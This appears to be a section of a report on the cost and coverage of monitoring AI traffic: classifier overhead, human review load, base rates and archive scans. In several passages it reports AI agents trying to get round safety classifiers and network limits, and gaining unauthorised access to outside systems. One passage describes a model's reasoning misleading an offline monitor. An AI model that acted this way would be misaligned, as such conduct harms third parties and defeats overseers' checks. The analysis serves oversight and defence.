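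The loop can also narrow the range of cases the classifier finds. A classifier trained on known cases gives high scores to similar ones, the reasoning model labels those, and the next classifier learns the same pattern more strongly. Reading a random sample of low-scoring conversations guards against this, as OpenAI does with 5% of the agent activity that its probes don't flag.

### When people are the limit

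Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day and its graders flag 0.05% of them, or 500,000, for review. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 16,700 hours a day, which would require about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At $30 an hour, the reviewers cost about $500,000 a day.

If the conversations average 1,000 tokens, a classifier with 1% overhead costs about $3,800 a day, so paying people to review the flags would cost 130 times as much as the screening. It would also cost more than having the 100-billion-parameter grader read every conversation. A developer in this position should spend more on compute to reduce the number of flags.

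Reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless conversations. The next table uses the same total of 500,000 flags and the assumption that the graders catch 90% of the harmful conversations.

| Harmful conversations | Number per day | Caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 900 | 0.18% |

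The 100-billion-parameter grader could recheck the flagged conversations before people review them. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, rechecking all 500,000 in the middle row would cost about $190 a day. Suppose the grader confirms 95% of the 9,000 correct flags and 1% of the 491,000 false ones. People would then receive about 13,500 flags, 64% of them correct, and 56 reviewers could handle them. The 1% may be optimistic, because the second grader is more likely to make mistakes on conversations that the first grader got wrong. If it were 10%, people would receive about 58,000 flags, 15% of them correct.

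Developers can instead raise the score at which the first grader flags an item, but it will then miss more of what they want to catch. In 2024, *Toxicity Detection for Free* reported that the best toxicity detectors of the time caught few toxic prompts when set to raise few false alarms.

Agent monitoring has the same difficulty when serious misbehaviour is rare. During internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, at a rate below 0.01%. If one record in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 80% of the bad records and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, like the best one for sandbagging in the previous section, is correct in only about one alert in 600. In the earlier example, where 2% of sessions were bad, one alert in four was correct.

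### Reading everything afterwards

A developer can also cover every conversation long after it took place, as Anthropic did in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

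Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Knowing who had written the transcripts let Anthropic explain 95% of the flags, which saved far more human reading than a slightly better grader would have.

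Anthropic's bill isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose each exchange has one human turn of 200 tokens, the instructions add 300 tokens, and input costs $3 per million tokens. Sonnet 5 would then process 66.5 billion tokens for about $200,000. If the instructions were 2,300 tokens long and the model processed them again each time, the price would be about $1 million, or under a cent per exchange. With the shorter instructions, a company running its own grader with 100 billion active parameters would need about 9,300 hours of rented H100 time, which would cost $26,000. People reading one exchange a minute would need 2.2 million hours.

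A late scan can't block an answer that a user has already received. If Sonnet 5 was given only the human turns, it could also have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous reply. Having people check the unflagged transcripts gives only weak reassurance. If staff read 3,000 at random and found nothing harmful, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful, which could still be a great many in an archive of this size.

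Anthropic's search for cyber incidents shows how much compute a lightweight first pass can save. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases in which Claude reached the real internet, and found three incidents in which it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that had them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

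The first pass sent Claude 1.9% of the transcripts. If transcripts averaged 20,000 tokens, reviewing that share at $3 per million tokens would cost about $550,000, compared with $29 million for all 481 million. Escalated transcripts are probably longer than average, so the real saving may be smaller. The filter suits this question because an agent can hardly attack a system on the internet without an address appearing in its transcript, but few kinds of misbehaviour leave such a simple trace.

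### Prices, traffic and who pays

If the price of grading a token falls by a factor of a each year and traffic grows by a factor of g, the annual bill changes by a factor of g/a. For example, if the price falls to a third each year while agents' traffic grows fivefold, the bill rises by two thirds a year.

Cheaper inference doesn't by itself lower the overhead, because the main model usually gets cheaper too. The overhead falls only if graders get smaller or more efficient relative to the models they check. Falling prices help most with a fixed archive, which a developer can search again later with a better model for less money.

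Human review doesn't get cheaper in this way. If traffic grows fivefold each year and the flag rate stays at 0.05%, the 500,000 daily flags become 12.5 million after two years. To keep the same number of reviewers, the developer would have to lower the flag rate to 0.002%.

OpenAI promised not to pass monitoring costs on to customers, The Next Web reported, but that promise concerned internal research. OpenAI has since added similar monitoring whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost". A company can absorb this for a time, but if every agent session needs monitoring, the cost is part of providing the service and will probably affect prices.

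According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure in the quoted remarks. The closest published figure is still OpenAI's report that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

### Conversations the developer may not keep

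Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't retain their conversations. The company can still run a probe or classifier while it processes a request, with the same overhead as for other customers. But it can't search the conversations again when it discovers a gap in its filters, and human reviewers can't read the conversations that a grader flags.

Misuse spread over many requests is especially hard to detect without stored text. Twenty requests may each look like ordinary programming but together amount to an attack. The company could keep only a score for each request, which takes a few bytes, but the score covers only what the grader was set to detect at the time.

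In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for such customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system helps them spot misuse of Claude spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This allows longer histories to be checked, though a customer that is itself misusing the model has little reason to help.

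### Is cheap full coverage worth having?

The argument for covering everything is mostly that it takes little compute or money. Running a probe on every token adds almost no compute, and Anthropic's production classifiers add about 1%. Even using a large model to search a year of contractor conversations costs little for a company of that size. A 5% sample offers no protection when a single reply could help someone make a weapon. A developer who could have screened everything for 1% more compute has a poor excuse for not doing so.

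The opposing worry is that people will take "100% monitored" as a measure of safety, when it only measures how much text some grader processed. Suppose a small classifier processes every conversation and catches 90% of the harmful ones of the kind it was trained to detect, but none of a new kind. A large grader processes a random 5% of conversations and catches 80% of the harmful ones in that sample, whichever kind they are. The table gives each grader's chance of catching at least one harmful conversation, assuming its misses are independent.

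| Case | Small classifier on everything | Large grader on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of a familiar kind | 90% | 4% |
| One conversation of a new kind | 0% | 4% |
| A user with 20 of a familiar kind | almost 100% | 56% |
| A user with 20 of a new kind | 0% | 56% |

If a new kind of harmful conversation keeps happening, it will eventually turn up in the sample the large grader reads, because the sample's misses are mostly due to chance. Repetition doesn't help the classifier, whose misses are systematic. Neither is likely to catch a single conversation of a new kind, so the developer has to rely on the main model to refuse. With 2 billion parameters for the classifier and 100 billion for the large grader, running both adds 7% to the main model's compute.

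A stronger grader can also miss things systematically. In a test on the cyber incidents, Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled the monitor. Running the same monitors on more transcripts wouldn't have helped, although Anthropic's separate live monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

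Coverage figures also depend on what the developer counts as the total. SecurityBrief's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored applies to OpenAI's internal coding agents, while METR's broader estimate was that up to a quarter of agent activity went unmonitored. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, left out the contractor platforms, so any coverage figure based on it would have omitted those 133 million exchanges. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as believing there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

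Sampling at any rate will miss traffic that isn't on the list being sampled. Developers could look for this traffic by comparing the number of tokens their servers process with the number their graders read, for each product and type of access. This comparison takes almost no compute, and on the contractor platforms it would have shown a large gap within days.
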